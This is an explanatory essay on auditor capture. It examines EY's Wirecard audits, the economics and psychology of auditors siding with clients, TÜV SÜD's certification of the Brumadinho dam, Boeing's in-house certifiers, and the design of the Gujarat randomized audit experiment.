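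EY also had an easy way to test the business. The auditors could have found the bank's address themselves and asked it directly to confirm the balance, the owner and any restrictions. The trustee held the accounts, so it might have had to consent, but EY could have asked for consent and treated a refusal as a reason to withhold its opinion. Wirecard's contract with Citadelle gave Wirecard no right to bank statements or balance confirmations, which was odd for a company entrusting so much money to a stranger.

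EY instead accepted letters from Citadelle. Those for 2015 and 2016 were not addressed to EY, and Wambach's team found nothing to show that Citadelle had sent them to EY directly. The letters had other oddities:

- One named the wrong Wirecard subsidiary as the owner of the money.
- The e-mail address on the letterhead changed during 2016, and one version was a Yahoo account.
- A letter of May 2016 reported €41.5 million for Al Alam in an account that otherwise belonged to Senjo. Its signatory appeared in EY's own research as the company secretary of a Senjo company, so he may have been working for both the trustee and a partner.
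- One account held €84 million in November 2016, according to Citadelle, but the files contain no confirmation for the end of the year, the date that mattered for the accounts.

EY's files do not show that anyone followed these up. The firm also failed for several years to request crucial account information from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times carried in April 2024.

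A similar fraud had already given EY's partners reason to write to the bank themselves. In January 2009 the chairman of Satyam, an Indian software company, confessed that about $1 billion of its reported cash did not exist. Satyam had supported the balances with forged bank documents. In 2011 the SEC found that Satyam's auditors, Indian affiliates of PwC, had let the company's managers send and collect the bank confirmations.

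### The 2016 accounts and the whistleblower

In early summer 2016, an audit partner at EY India warned EY's German auditors about Hermes, a group of Indian payment companies that Wirecard had recently bought. He reported allegations that senior Wirecard managers secretly owned part of the fund that had sold Hermes. The seller stood to receive a further €110 million if Hermes met certain targets, and Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, had allegedly given instructions for faking the sales needed to meet them. The partner also said that Hermes's finance chief had asked him what "personal compensation" he would expect for accepting the figures. A second EY India partner backed him up.

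On 8 September Ley told EY that he would disclose his personal finances. Four days later he refused, and on the same day Wirecard's management board hired EY's forensic unit to investigate the allegations, in what EY called Project Ring. The investigators were now working for a board whose members might be implicated, and they depended on Wirecard for their data. By February 2017 Wirecard had still not provided a reliable set of transactions.

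On 29 March EY told Wirecard's management and supervisory boards that it would qualify its opinion unless it received good answers to more than 20 questions, many of them about Project Ring. Markus Braun, the chief executive, met the auditors on 3 April. He blamed the allegations on two people's dislike of each other and promised that the investigation would continue. On 4 April the forensic unit reported signs that someone had deliberately raised Hermes's profit. It listed the other three allegations as pending because it had not yet conducted interviews or reviewed e-mails. EY signed a clean opinion on 5 April.

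Most of what EY received that week was statements from Wirecard's management board. EY's auditors answered seven of the forensic unit's eight findings about Hermes's profit by citing discussions with the board and the investigators. To settle who owned the selling fund, the auditors had managers sign a declaration that they had no stake in it. Von Erffa, whom the whistleblower had accused, was one of the signers. EY also counted its own estimate of Hermes's revenue as support, although it differed from the reported figure by 46%.

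The auditors knew this evidence was weak. In their planning slides for the 2016 audit, they ranked managers' statements below evidence from outsiders and wrote that such statements needed further support.

The 2016 audit fits the definition of a discovery failure less neatly than the rest of the case, because it was partly a reporting failure too. EY had strong signs of a falsehood and disclosed them to the supervisory board. At the final meeting on 5 April, it even warned that management had not addressed matters that could threaten the company's survival. The board's chairman said he was pleased with the clean opinion. Wirecard's investors, like Enron's, saw only the opinion.

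Project Ring dragged on until April 2018, when Wirecard's management ended it. The forensic unit wrote that it had found transactions and connections that might support the allegations, but that it had neither confirmed nor refuted them. EY's auditors recorded no effect on the accounts.

### The 2017 and 2018 accounts

EY visited one partner each year, asked about its business and looked at its computer systems. In 2015 the auditors also bought items on merchants' websites and traced the payments in Al Alam's system, which showed that at least some customers were real. But a few purchases could not show that the partners processed enough payments to account for hundreds of millions in revenue.

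Other information in the files suggested the opposite. Al Alam, a Dubai company, paid Wirecard about €40 million by cheque between 2015 and 2017, but the cheques were printed in German and drawn on Wirecard's own bank. A credit agency put Al Alam's 2016 revenue at $3 million, while Al Alam gave EY figures of several hundred million. Those figures also contained arithmetical errors. EY obtained no annual accounts from any partner until the audit for 2018.

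Wambach's team later went through 90 gigabytes of EY's data for a confidential study of the 2018 audit. The team found that EY had apparently confirmed the revenue only indirectly, through letters from the partners and the trustee, and had not fully audited the payment systems of Senjo and Al Alam, The Irish Times reported. In its first report, the team had suggested that EY could have tested the partners' statements by asking the merchants to confirm their dealings, or by comparing the statements with the terms Wirecard had on file for each merchant.

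### The warning signs

German auditing standards list warning signs that were present in earlier frauds. Wambach's team found no analysis of that list in EY's files for 2015 and 2016. EY had noted the risk of inflated revenue but not the risk that senior managers would override controls, which the standards require auditors to presume exists. The team then checked the partner business against the list and found seven warning signs.

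| Warning sign | What the files or press showed |
|---|---|
| Deals with no clear business purpose | Wirecard kept adding security although the partners already had several layers of protection |
| Cash lagging behind sales | Payments from partners were small compared with the revenue they supposedly generated |
| Senior managers handling routine matters | Marsalek personally wrote memos vouching for partners and debts |
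| Doubts about managers' integrity | Evidence arrived just before the deadline or not at all, and management ended Project Ring early |
| Poor records | Partners' statements had no invoice numbers, so nobody could match payments to them |
| Critical press | The Financial Times questioned the accounts from 2015, and others followed in 2016 and 2017 |
| Close partners and high margins | The partner business earned higher margins than Wirecard's own bank, although Wirecard did less of the work |

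Rödl & Partner concedes that hindsight makes this exercise easier, and says only that the signs could have led EY to be more sceptical and do more work. Some of the signs have innocent explanations. For example, risky merchants pay higher fees, and short sellers sometimes spread false rumours. But EY's files showed both high fees for risk and no losses at all, which are hard to reconcile.

### KPMG's special audit

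In October 2019 the Financial Times published documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, one of EY's main competitors, to examine the allegations independently. KPMG's tasks included establishing whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 was real.

In its April 2020 report, KPMG wrote that it could not say whether the revenue existed. It had not received the transaction data it needed, the partners had not cooperated fully, and it lacked adequate bank evidence for about €1 billion supposedly in the escrow accounts.

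KPMG had not proved a fraud. It lacked much the same evidence that EY had lacked for years, but the two firms responded differently. KPMG's job was to answer particular questions, so "we could not verify this" was a proper answer. EY had to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and in 2017 Wirecard had scheduled its results press conference for the day after EY signed. Serious doubts about the partners in 2017 would also have cast doubt on the opinions EY had signed in 2015 and 2016, whereas KPMG had no earlier opinions to defend. KPMG also reported to the supervisory board, while EY's forensic unit had taken its instructions on Project Ring from the managers.

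While KPMG was working, Wirecard's management board replaced Citadelle with a new trustee in the Philippines. EY then received balance confirmations in the names of two Philippine banks, dated March 2020 and addressed to EY. Both banks later said the documents were false. A confirmation that appears to come straight from a bank is worthless unless the auditor has made sure the bank wrote it.

On 16 June EY wrote to the chairman of the supervisory board about possible irregularities and refused to approve the accounts for 2019. The disclosure about the missing €1.9 billion followed within days. EY deserves credit for refusing, though it could have run the same test in any year since 2015.

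### How far this was capture

Wirecard was far too small to pay EY anything close to the $52 million that Enron paid Andersen in 2000. That would have been about 6% of Wirecard's 2015 revenue, so fees on Enron's scale cannot explain EY's conduct.

EY had other business with Wirecard, including Project Ring, which was a paid engagement. EY India had also received enquiries about several consulting jobs and won some of them. EY's auditors pointed this out themselves when Ley claimed that relations between EY India and Hermes's finance chief were strained. These ties look minor compared with Andersen's integrated audit. Project Ring mattered mainly because it let the managers under suspicion delay and finally end an inquiry into themselves.

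EY also brought in forensic specialists, went to the supervisory board over management's objections, and threatened in writing to qualify its opinion, which an auditor who simply wanted to please would not have done. The inquiry's report describes nothing like Andersen's removal of Carl Bass, the expert who kept objecting to Enron's accounting.

EY has repeatedly said that it was deceived and that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith. Deception explains much of the case. Someone produced false confirmations, and German standards allow auditors to treat a client's documents as genuine unless there are signs that they are not. But EY had such signs about PayEasy by March 2015, and it could have contacted the Singapore bank despite the forgeries. Poor work therefore explains more of the record than deception alone does, especially EY's failure to obtain reliable evidence about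 the cash.

Capture best explains what the auditors did in the first week of April 2017. They had said what evidence they needed, did not get it, and signed anyway after the suspects gave their word. Time pressure, a wish to avoid a public break with a celebrated company, and reluctance to question their own past opinions could all have influenced them without their consciously deciding to help Wirecard. This is an inference from their conduct, because the inquiry found no memo like the one in which Andersen's partners discussed Enron's future fees. The length of the relationship probably contributed too, and Germany has since tightened its limit on how long a firm may audit the same listed company.

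### Sanctions and lawsuits

Germany's audit oversight body, APAS, and its financial regulator, BaFin, both failed to prevent the scandal. In April 2023 APAS banned EY from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany for two years. It also fined EY and five current and former employees up to €500,000 each, according to The Irish Times (2023). By then EY had lost several large clients, including Commerzbank and the state development bank KfW.

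Reports differ on what APAS decided about blame. In 2023 The Irish Times reported that APAS had made no formal decision on whether EY had acted negligently or with intent. In an article that The Irish Times carried in April 2024, unnamed people with direct knowledge of the investigation said that APAS had judged the audits at least negligent, and in some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent. They said people inside EY were relieved, because German law caps an auditor's liability unless it acted with intent.

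EY appealed against the penalties but dropped the appeal in March 2024. It said it disagreed with some of APAS's findings but accepted the sanctions to end the proceedings. It has also said it "deeply regrets" not finding the fraud sooner.

Braun went on trial in Munich in December 2022 with von Erffa and a third former manager, Oliver Bellenhaus, who had run the Dubai subsidiary at the centre of the partner business. Braun denies the charges. Marsalek had fled Germany in June 2020. The presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said in court that if EY had acted differently, the fraud would have come to light more than a year earlier. In April 2024 Munich prosecutors were still investigating current and former EY partners over the audits, and Wirecard's administrator and former shareholders were suing EY for billions of euros.

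## Why auditors give way to the companies that pay them

Andersen and EY both signed clean opinions after seeing good reasons to withhold them. Auditor capture occurs when an auditor's judgement comes to serve the company it audits. A captured auditor may keep quiet about a known falsehood, causing a reporting failure like Andersen's, or stop looking once the evidence becomes awkward, causing a discovery failure like EY's.

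### What separates capture from other failures

Errors that favour the client are weak evidence that an auditor is captured rather than incompetent. An auditor who merely lacks skill should err in both directions, but a company that the auditor wrongly accuses will protest until somebody corrects the mistake, and nobody protests about a fraud that went unnoticed. The errors that survive therefore mostly favour the client in either case. How the auditor responds after noticing a problem is a better guide, which is why EY's decision to sign in April 2017 looks more like capture than its failure to write to the bank in Singapore.

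A company can deceive even a skilled, independent auditor, but deception often accompanies capture because a lenient auditor is easier to deceive. Unlike bribery, capture doesn't require the auditor to knowingly accept something in return for a false report, and a captured auditor may sincerely believe the audit opinion they give.

Economists also call a regulator captured when it comes to serve the industry it supervises. An industry has to win a regulator over, for instance by lobbying or by offering its officials jobs, whereas an ordinary company auditor depends on the company it audits from the first day, because that company pays it.

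### Five routes to capture

The most obvious reason auditors give way is that their fees come from the companies they audit. A company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can look for another firm that will accept its accounting, a practice called opinion shopping. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) point out in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that auditors win business by promising to be helpful and accommodating, and win few clients by stressing their duty to be independent. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing systems in nine industries and describes auditors chosen by the auditee as "lenient for re-selection". It expects auditors appointed by a public body to compete for re-selection on quality. Both descriptions are idealised types drawn from earlier research, so they show auditors' incentives rather than measure how lenient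 auditors were.

Self-review creates a different pressure, because an auditor examining work its own firm designed has to admit the firm's mistake to report the client's. Andersen was in this position with the Raptors, entities it had helped Enron set up. A firm's past audits can create similar pressure, as EY's earlier opinions on Wirecard may have done. This can happen even if the firm has sold no consulting.

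Auditors give way partly because they know their clients personally and rarely know the investors. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article by Bazerman and two colleagues, argued that people worry less about harming a statistical victim than a known one. A qualified opinion causes immediate trouble for a finance director the auditor sees every week, while a false clean opinion might hurt thousands of shareholders the auditor will probably never meet. Rotation rules try to interrupt these relationships, and researchers have studied whether long ones weaken audits.

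Some auditors hope to work for the client one day, and they may go easy on it to stay in its finance director's favor even if the company has offered them nothing. The hope could also make them stricter, because honest managers might want to hire someone who found an error that others missed. But managers who are hiding a fraud would prefer someone more lenient, so hopes of a job probably do the most damage at the companies where investors most need a strict auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses part of this problem by making a firm give up the audit if a member of its audit team takes a top finance job at the client within a year of working on it.

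The fifth route is the company's control over the scope of the audit and the auditor's access, and sometimes over what happens to the findings. Wirecard, for example, delivered documents so late that the auditor had only hours to read them. Raji and colleagues point to audits of companies' environmental and social claims, where auditors have struggled to get access and companies can use nondisclosure agreements to keep the results secret.

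Even with good access, auditors usually start from the client's figure. Moore and colleagues note that auditors rarely have to make their own valuation and normally decide only whether the client's is acceptable. They suspected that approving someone else's biased number would be psychologically easier than producing one. In an experiment, they asked some professional auditors to work out the right accounting before judging the company's version and others to do it afterwards, but the order made no significant difference.

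### When silence pays

Fee dependence lends itself to a simple calculation, which rests on four premises:

1. The auditor has found a material falsehood.
2. If the auditor reports it, the client leaves and takes with it future profits worth V.
3. If the auditor stays silent, it keeps V, but there is a probability p that the falsehood comes to light and costs the auditor L.
4. The auditor chooses whichever option leaves it richer.

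It follows that the auditor stays silent when

V > p × L

or, put another way, when the chance of exposure is lower than V divided by L.

A client that paid as much every year as Enron paid in 2000 would bring its auditor about $52 million in profit over five years if a fifth of its fees were profit. If exposure would cost the firm $1 billion in damages, fines and lost business, the firm makes more by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below 5.2%. At a 3% chance, silence has an expected cost of $30 million and saves $52 million. At 10%, the expected cost is $100 million, and the firm does better by reporting.

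The 5.2% covers all five years, so silence may be riskier than it looks. An auditor might accept a 2% chance of exposure each year, but over five years that adds up to almost 10%. To justify staying silent, the auditor would need to believe the yearly chance was only about 1%.

Premise 2 also overstates what an auditor loses by reporting. Some clients would correct the accounts and keep the auditor, because investors notice when a company dismisses its auditor after a quarrel, and the next auditor might object too. If there is an even chance that the client stays, reporting costs the firm an expected $26 million, and silence pays only if the chance of being caught is below 2.6%. Premise 4 leaves out conscience. The inequality is therefore better for identifying the pressure on auditors than for predicting what a particular auditor will do.

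The partner in charge has different incentives from her firm. Suppose she earns $1 million a year, losing the client would halve her pay for five years, and exposure would end her career ten years early. Losing the client would then cost her $2.5 million and exposure would cost her $10 million, so she gains from staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If the chance is 10%, she would be better off hiding the falsehood, even though the firm would want her to report it.

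A partner close to retirement may be even more tempted to stay silent. With three years left, she would lose $1.5 million by reporting and $3 million if her silence were exposed, so she expects to lose less by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 50%. Prison or personal liability would raise her loss from exposure and lower these thresholds. But as long as the firm's clients and its other partners bear part of the damage, she has less reason to be careful than the firm does.

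### The value of a firm's reputation

DeAngelo argues that large audit firms deserve more trust because they have more clients to lose, which makes L larger. In theory, the argument is very strong. Andersen's revenue in 2000 was more than $8 billion, so on the same assumptions about profit, its business was worth roughly $8 billion over five years. If exposure would destroy all of that value, keeping quiet for a $52 million client is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 0.65%. Andersen's partners could hardly have been that confident of avoiding exposure with a client as prominent as Enron.

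But exposure rarely destroys an audit firm. Andersen was fined only $7 million over Waste Management. If a fine that size were the only penalty, with no lawsuits or lost clients, a firm would profit from staying silent about a $52 million client even if it were certain to be exposed. EY also survived the Wirecard scandal. Large companies have only four big audit firms to choose from, which limits how many can leave one after a scandal.

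| Who decides, with assumed figures | Gain from silence | Loss if exposed | Silence pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that would lose its whole business | $52 million | $8 billion | 0.65% |
| A firm that would lose $1 billion | $52 million | $1 billion | 5.2% |
| A partner with ten years left | $2.5 million | $10 million | 25% |
| A partner with three years left | $1.5 million | $3 million | 50% |

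Andersen collapsed after prosecutors had charged it with a crime, and no one can tell how many clients would have left over the audits alone, so its collapse does not prove that the market severely punishes false audit opinions. Concern for a firm's reputation probably has the most influence on its leaders, because they share in its long-term profits.

### Consulting fees and the quality of audits

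If fees sway auditors, companies that pay their auditor more for other services should get more lenient audits, but the extra fees should make little difference if auditors care more about their reputation. Researchers could test these predictions once American companies began publishing the payments in 2001.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson examined about 3,000 companies in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002). Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Their profits also included larger discretionary accruals, which are adjustments based on managers' estimates rather than on cash received or paid. Both are possible signs that managers were manipulating the figures and that auditors were allowing it.

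However, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis in *Do Non-Audit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, using a measure of accruals that adjusted for each company's financial performance. They found no systematic evidence that consulting had compromised the auditors.

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) used a tougher test. It examined which financially troubled companies received a going-concern warning, a public statement that the auditor doubts the company can survive the coming year. Clients hate these warnings, so a captured auditor should avoid giving them. Companies that paid more in non-audit fees were not significantly less likely to receive one. The researchers thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation outweighed the fees, as DeAngelo would have expected.

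Restatements are more direct evidence of a failed audit, because a company that restates its accounts admits that the earlier figures were wrong. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared the fees that restating companies paid their auditors from 1995 to 2000 with the fees paid by similar companies that did not restate. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for internal audit or the design of financial information systems, two services that had worried Congress. Restatements were less common among companies that paid their auditor more for tax work and more common among those that paid more for miscellaneous other services.

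The finding on tax suggests that consulting can affect the two parts of audit quality in opposite directions. A firm that prepares a company's tax returns learns a lot about the business, which could help it discover errors, but the extra fees make it less willing to report them. If these effects roughly cancel out, a study of the final accounts will find little difference even though capture is real. Companies that buy a lot of consulting also tend to be large and complicated, so the effect of the fees is hard to separate from that of the complexity.

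These studies fairly clearly rule out a large and uniform effect of consulting fees. They cannot show what happens when the company being audited stops paying for the audit itself, because every company in them paid its own auditor. An experiment in Gujarat comes much closer to testing this, because it changed who appointed and paid environmental auditors.

### Bias without a decision to be biased

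The inequality assumes that auditors know they have found a falsehood and decide what to do about it. In their 1997 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Bazerman and his colleagues argued that the trouble starts earlier, when auditors interpret ambiguous evidence in the client's favour without noticing. The article opens with Phar-Mor, an American drugstore chain whose auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, missed $985 million of overstated earnings over three years. A jury found Coopers & Lybrand liable to investors for fraud, but the article maintained that even the most honest auditors would sometimes fail when they depend on the client, because objectivity is then "psychologically impossible".

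Moore and colleagues later tested part of this claim on 139 auditors at one of the four biggest American firms. Each auditor read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other half. If the imagined employer made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred.

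Eight percentage points means roughly two extra approvals for every five auditors. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* reported that auditors were 30% more likely to approve, a relative figure that makes the effect sound larger. The participants had all recently moved from Andersen after its conviction, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", so they had good reason to guard against bias. They still favoured a fictional employer. But they had nothing at stake, and auditors doing a real audit might take more care.

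Moore and colleagues then tested whether money or personal ties caused the bias. They used members of the public because money and ties are hard to separate in real audits. In one experiment, 112 people formed groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. The advisers first gave their side a valuation. Afterwards they wrote down an estimate that neither side would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million value set by eight professors.

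Advisers to sellers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and advisers to buyers at $9.8 million. The researchers had paid some advisers a fixed fee, tied others' pay to the price, and given others the prospect of more business from the person they advised, but these differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. The advisers knew they were biased but badly underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, yet their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

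A further experiment kept pay fixed and varied how well the advisers knew the people they worked for. Some never met them, while others spent a few minutes chatting with them about home towns and hobbies. The advisers again favoured their own side. Those who had never met the person they worked for were somewhat less biased, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Money and friendship may still matter to auditors. The experiments had only about nine advisers in each combination of role and condition, too few to detect a moderate effect. A few dollars and a short chat are also poor substitutes for a partner's income and years of working together. The experiments do support the conclusion that taking someone's side can shift what a person believes even when honesty pays better.

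Moore and colleagues therefore see less promise in tougher penalties. Auditors can't correct a bias they don't notice, and punishment is distant and unlikely, while pressure from the client is immediate. Raising L in the inequality has little effect on an auditor who never makes the calculation. But both explanations can be true of the same audit, and may have been when Andersen's partners decided to keep Enron as a client.

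King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, challenged the claim that auditors cannot be objective. He paired 44 students playing managers with 44 playing auditors. Each manager chose how much of an investor's money to steal, and the auditor guessed the amount. A suspicious guess made the audit more expensive but more likely to catch the manager. If the audit missed a theft, the auditor might have to pay damages, but would find out only at the end.

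In some pairs, managers could send messages promising to behave and could let the auditor see their choices in early rounds. These auditors trusted their managers more, and the managers took advantage by stealing more. King then made some auditors feel part of a group by having them talk to one another during the instructions and saying he would tell the group which of them had the highest damages. The extra trust disappeared, although nobody's pay had changed.

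King concluded that audit firms should build strong teams. His game weakens the word "impossible", but its auditors earned a flat fee that the manager could not take away. They wanted to trust the manager because trust made their work cheaper. That is closer to EY's position when Wirecard offered it a convenient document than to an auditor's fear of losing a client. The group also helped because its members worried about missing fraud. If the members of a close-knit team worry about keeping the client instead, the team could push them the other way, and Andersen's Houston office had plenty of reasons to worry about losing Enron.

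### Paying auditors for bad news

If auditors gain by staying silent, an obvious answer is to pay them more for reporting. Economists have studied this idea in models where a principal (the shareholders) cannot see the conduct of an agent (the manager), and a supervisor (the auditor) checks the agent but may collude with him. Jean Tirole began this work in 1986. According to *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008), he showed that a supervisor whom the agent can corrupt may still be useful to the principal.

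If an adverse report would cost a manager €10 million, he would pay the auditor up to that much to suppress it. If the shareholders promise the auditor at least €10 million for proving a falsehood, the manager cannot outbid them. A bribe in these models can be any favour, so it could represent next year's audit contract.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that punishing managers more harshly can make collusion more expensive to prevent. If the manager's penalty in the example doubles to €20 million, so does the bribe he is willing to pay, and the shareholders must offer the auditor a larger reward to prevent collusion. The harshest possible penalty is therefore not the best one. In this model, auditors are worth using only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

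Kofman and Lawarree also compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never do. The best contract may have shareholders send in external auditors at random, so that every manager risks an honest check but shareholders don't pay for one each time. But the model assumes external auditors are honest. Andersen was external in the ordinary sense and behaved more like the model's internal auditor. To apply the result, shareholders would need a second auditor with no ties to the manager.

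Rewarding auditors for refusing bribes is less attractive if some would refuse them anyway. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both. Tolerating some collusion may then be cheaper, though it weakens the deterrent. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) found that if the principal cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits, and the agent can compromise the auditor easily enough, the audit becomes useless even with very stiff penalties for fraud.

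A reward for adverse findings can also tempt an auditor to make false ones, or to threaten to. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun compare a police officer who catches a drunk driver with one who watches for drivers running red lights. A bonus makes the first officer less willing to take a bribe, but it might tempt the second to accuse an innocent driver, or to demand money not to. They call this extortion and consider it worse than bribery. A bribe at least costs the guilty driver something, while extortion punishes people who have done nothing wrong, which gives them less reason to behave well.

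Whether a supervisor can extort money from the agent depends on whether evidence can be forged. Tirole assumed that a supervisor could hide evidence but not forge it. A threat to hide proof of good work is then not credible, because the supervisor gains nothing by carrying it out. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun instead let the supervisor and the agent forge evidence together, as a police officer and a driver might swap a blood sample. The principal now has to pay the supervisor for honestly reporting that she found nothing conclusive, since she might otherwise help the agent fake proof of good work. But she can also collect that payment by hiding real proof, so she can credibly threaten to do so unless the agent pays her. Preventing both bribery and extortion may cost so much that the principal does better to allow some bribery.

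For auditors, this suggests that bonuses are safest when outsiders can verify the finding. A bank's letter saying that an account doesn't exist could justify a bonus, if the auditor really got the letter from the bank. A bonus for challenging a manager's estimate of how many customers will pay their bills would be riskier, because the auditor could threaten to call even a reasonable estimate too high. Bonuses also wouldn't influence auditors like those in Moore's experiments, who sincerely think the client's estimate is fair.

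Audit firms commonly charge the same fee whatever their opinion, which removes the temptation to invent problems. But if the company being audited can dismiss the auditor for delivering bad news, the auditor still has a financial reason to give a clean opinion, because it wants to keep the contract next year.

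## Who appoints and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor both chooses and pays it. A reform can take away one of these powers and leave the other. If a regulator picks the auditor but the company still pays, the auditor doesn't have to fear dismissal but must still negotiate its fee with the people it is checking. If a common fund pays but the company still picks, the company can look for a lenient firm.

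### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, killing 272 people, including two unborn children. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified it as stable.

Brazil's mining regulator requires a specialist auditor to declare a dam stable twice a year, and work at the dam must stop without that declaration, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). The regulator relied on the declaration, but Vale chose and paid the engineers who signed it.

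Prosecutors said that before TÜV SÜD certified Vale's dam, Tractebel, a subsidiary of the French energy group Engie, had refused to do so. Vale then told Tractebel that it would no longer ask it for regular inspections, citing "divergences" over the criteria for judging safety, according to Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam*. The prosecutors relied on unnamed witnesses, but if their account is right, Vale was opinion shopping.

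TÜV SÜD had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site, according to the BBC's *Brazil dam*. Under one, signed in December 2017, it studied the risk of liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly flows like a liquid, and proposed remedies. One remedy failed in June 2018. TÜV SÜD was therefore reviewing its own work when it certified the dam, because it was also being paid to fix the dam's main weakness.

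On 13 May 2018 a TÜV SÜD employee wrote in an e-mail that the liquefaction study of the Brumadinho dam was almost finished, "but everything points that it won't pass". Internal documents from the same month, cited in a German lawsuit, indicate that employees warned that they could lose contracts with Vale if they refused to certify the dam, according to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026). Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, said in a deposition that he had felt "pressured" by Vale employees to certify it, Reuters reported. Prosecutors alleged that Vale executives told him to sign or risk losing the contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale, German auditing firm*.

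Accounts differ on how the dam eventually passed. Investigators told the BBC that TÜV SÜD had attached conditions to the certificate that a working mine could hardly meet, such as a ban on explosions around the site. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* describes a switch to new, faulty calculation methods. Both accounts could be true. In March 2019 TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams, because its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters".

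The e-mails suggest that the engineers found the weakness before they signed and failed to report it. Vale's power to appoint its auditor probably mattered more than the size of the fee. The €4 million was tiny for TÜV SÜD, which had revenue of about €2.5 billion, but its Brazilian engineers needed Vale's business, and Tractebel had already lost work by refusing to sign.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the declarations met Brazilian law and technical standards, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It also says nobody has conclusively shown that its certificate caused the collapse. In December 2026 a Munich court began hearing three TÜV SÜD engineers in a civil case brought by 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities. The plaintiffs want more than €600 million,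 and a ruling is not expected until 2027.

Sixteen people face criminal charges in Brazil, five of them from TÜV SÜD, according to the human rights organisation ECCHR. *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a Brazilian high court was considering requests that could void the criminal case. The SEC (2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. Vale denied the allegations (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022). The SEC's case ended in March 2023 with Vale paying $55.9 million, according to records at NYU Law.

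### Boeing's own certifiers

Boeing employs some of the people who check its aircraft for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, examines only part of a new airliner itself and lets certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, confirm on its behalf that designs meet its rules.

The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to AirInsight, a U.S. House committee found several instances in which authorized representatives failed to tell the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer.

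Boeing had always paid these employees, but until 2009 the FAA appointed them and they reported to the FAA. Boeing then began choosing them, and they reported to Boeing's managers.

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses the survey alongside the pressure on Boeing's factories to keep up production. The 39% does not show how many representatives gave in to pressure, or that pressure caused the failure to fix MCAS. The 29% may be more serious, because the FAA depended on the representatives to speak up.

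In 2020 Congress returned part of the power to appoint to the FAA by letting it approve each person Boeing selects, but Boeing still pays them.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing both who appoints the auditor and who pays comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded the state's pollution regulator to let them redesign its audit system for half of a group of factories and compare the two halves.

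Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict on paper, because audit firms could lose their licence for false reports and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

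Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (under $500) for an audit, but properly taking and testing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors could not have been doing the measurements they reported.

The sample contained all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly put 233 into the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

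1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. The researchers had raised the money, so the factories paid nothing.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
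4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

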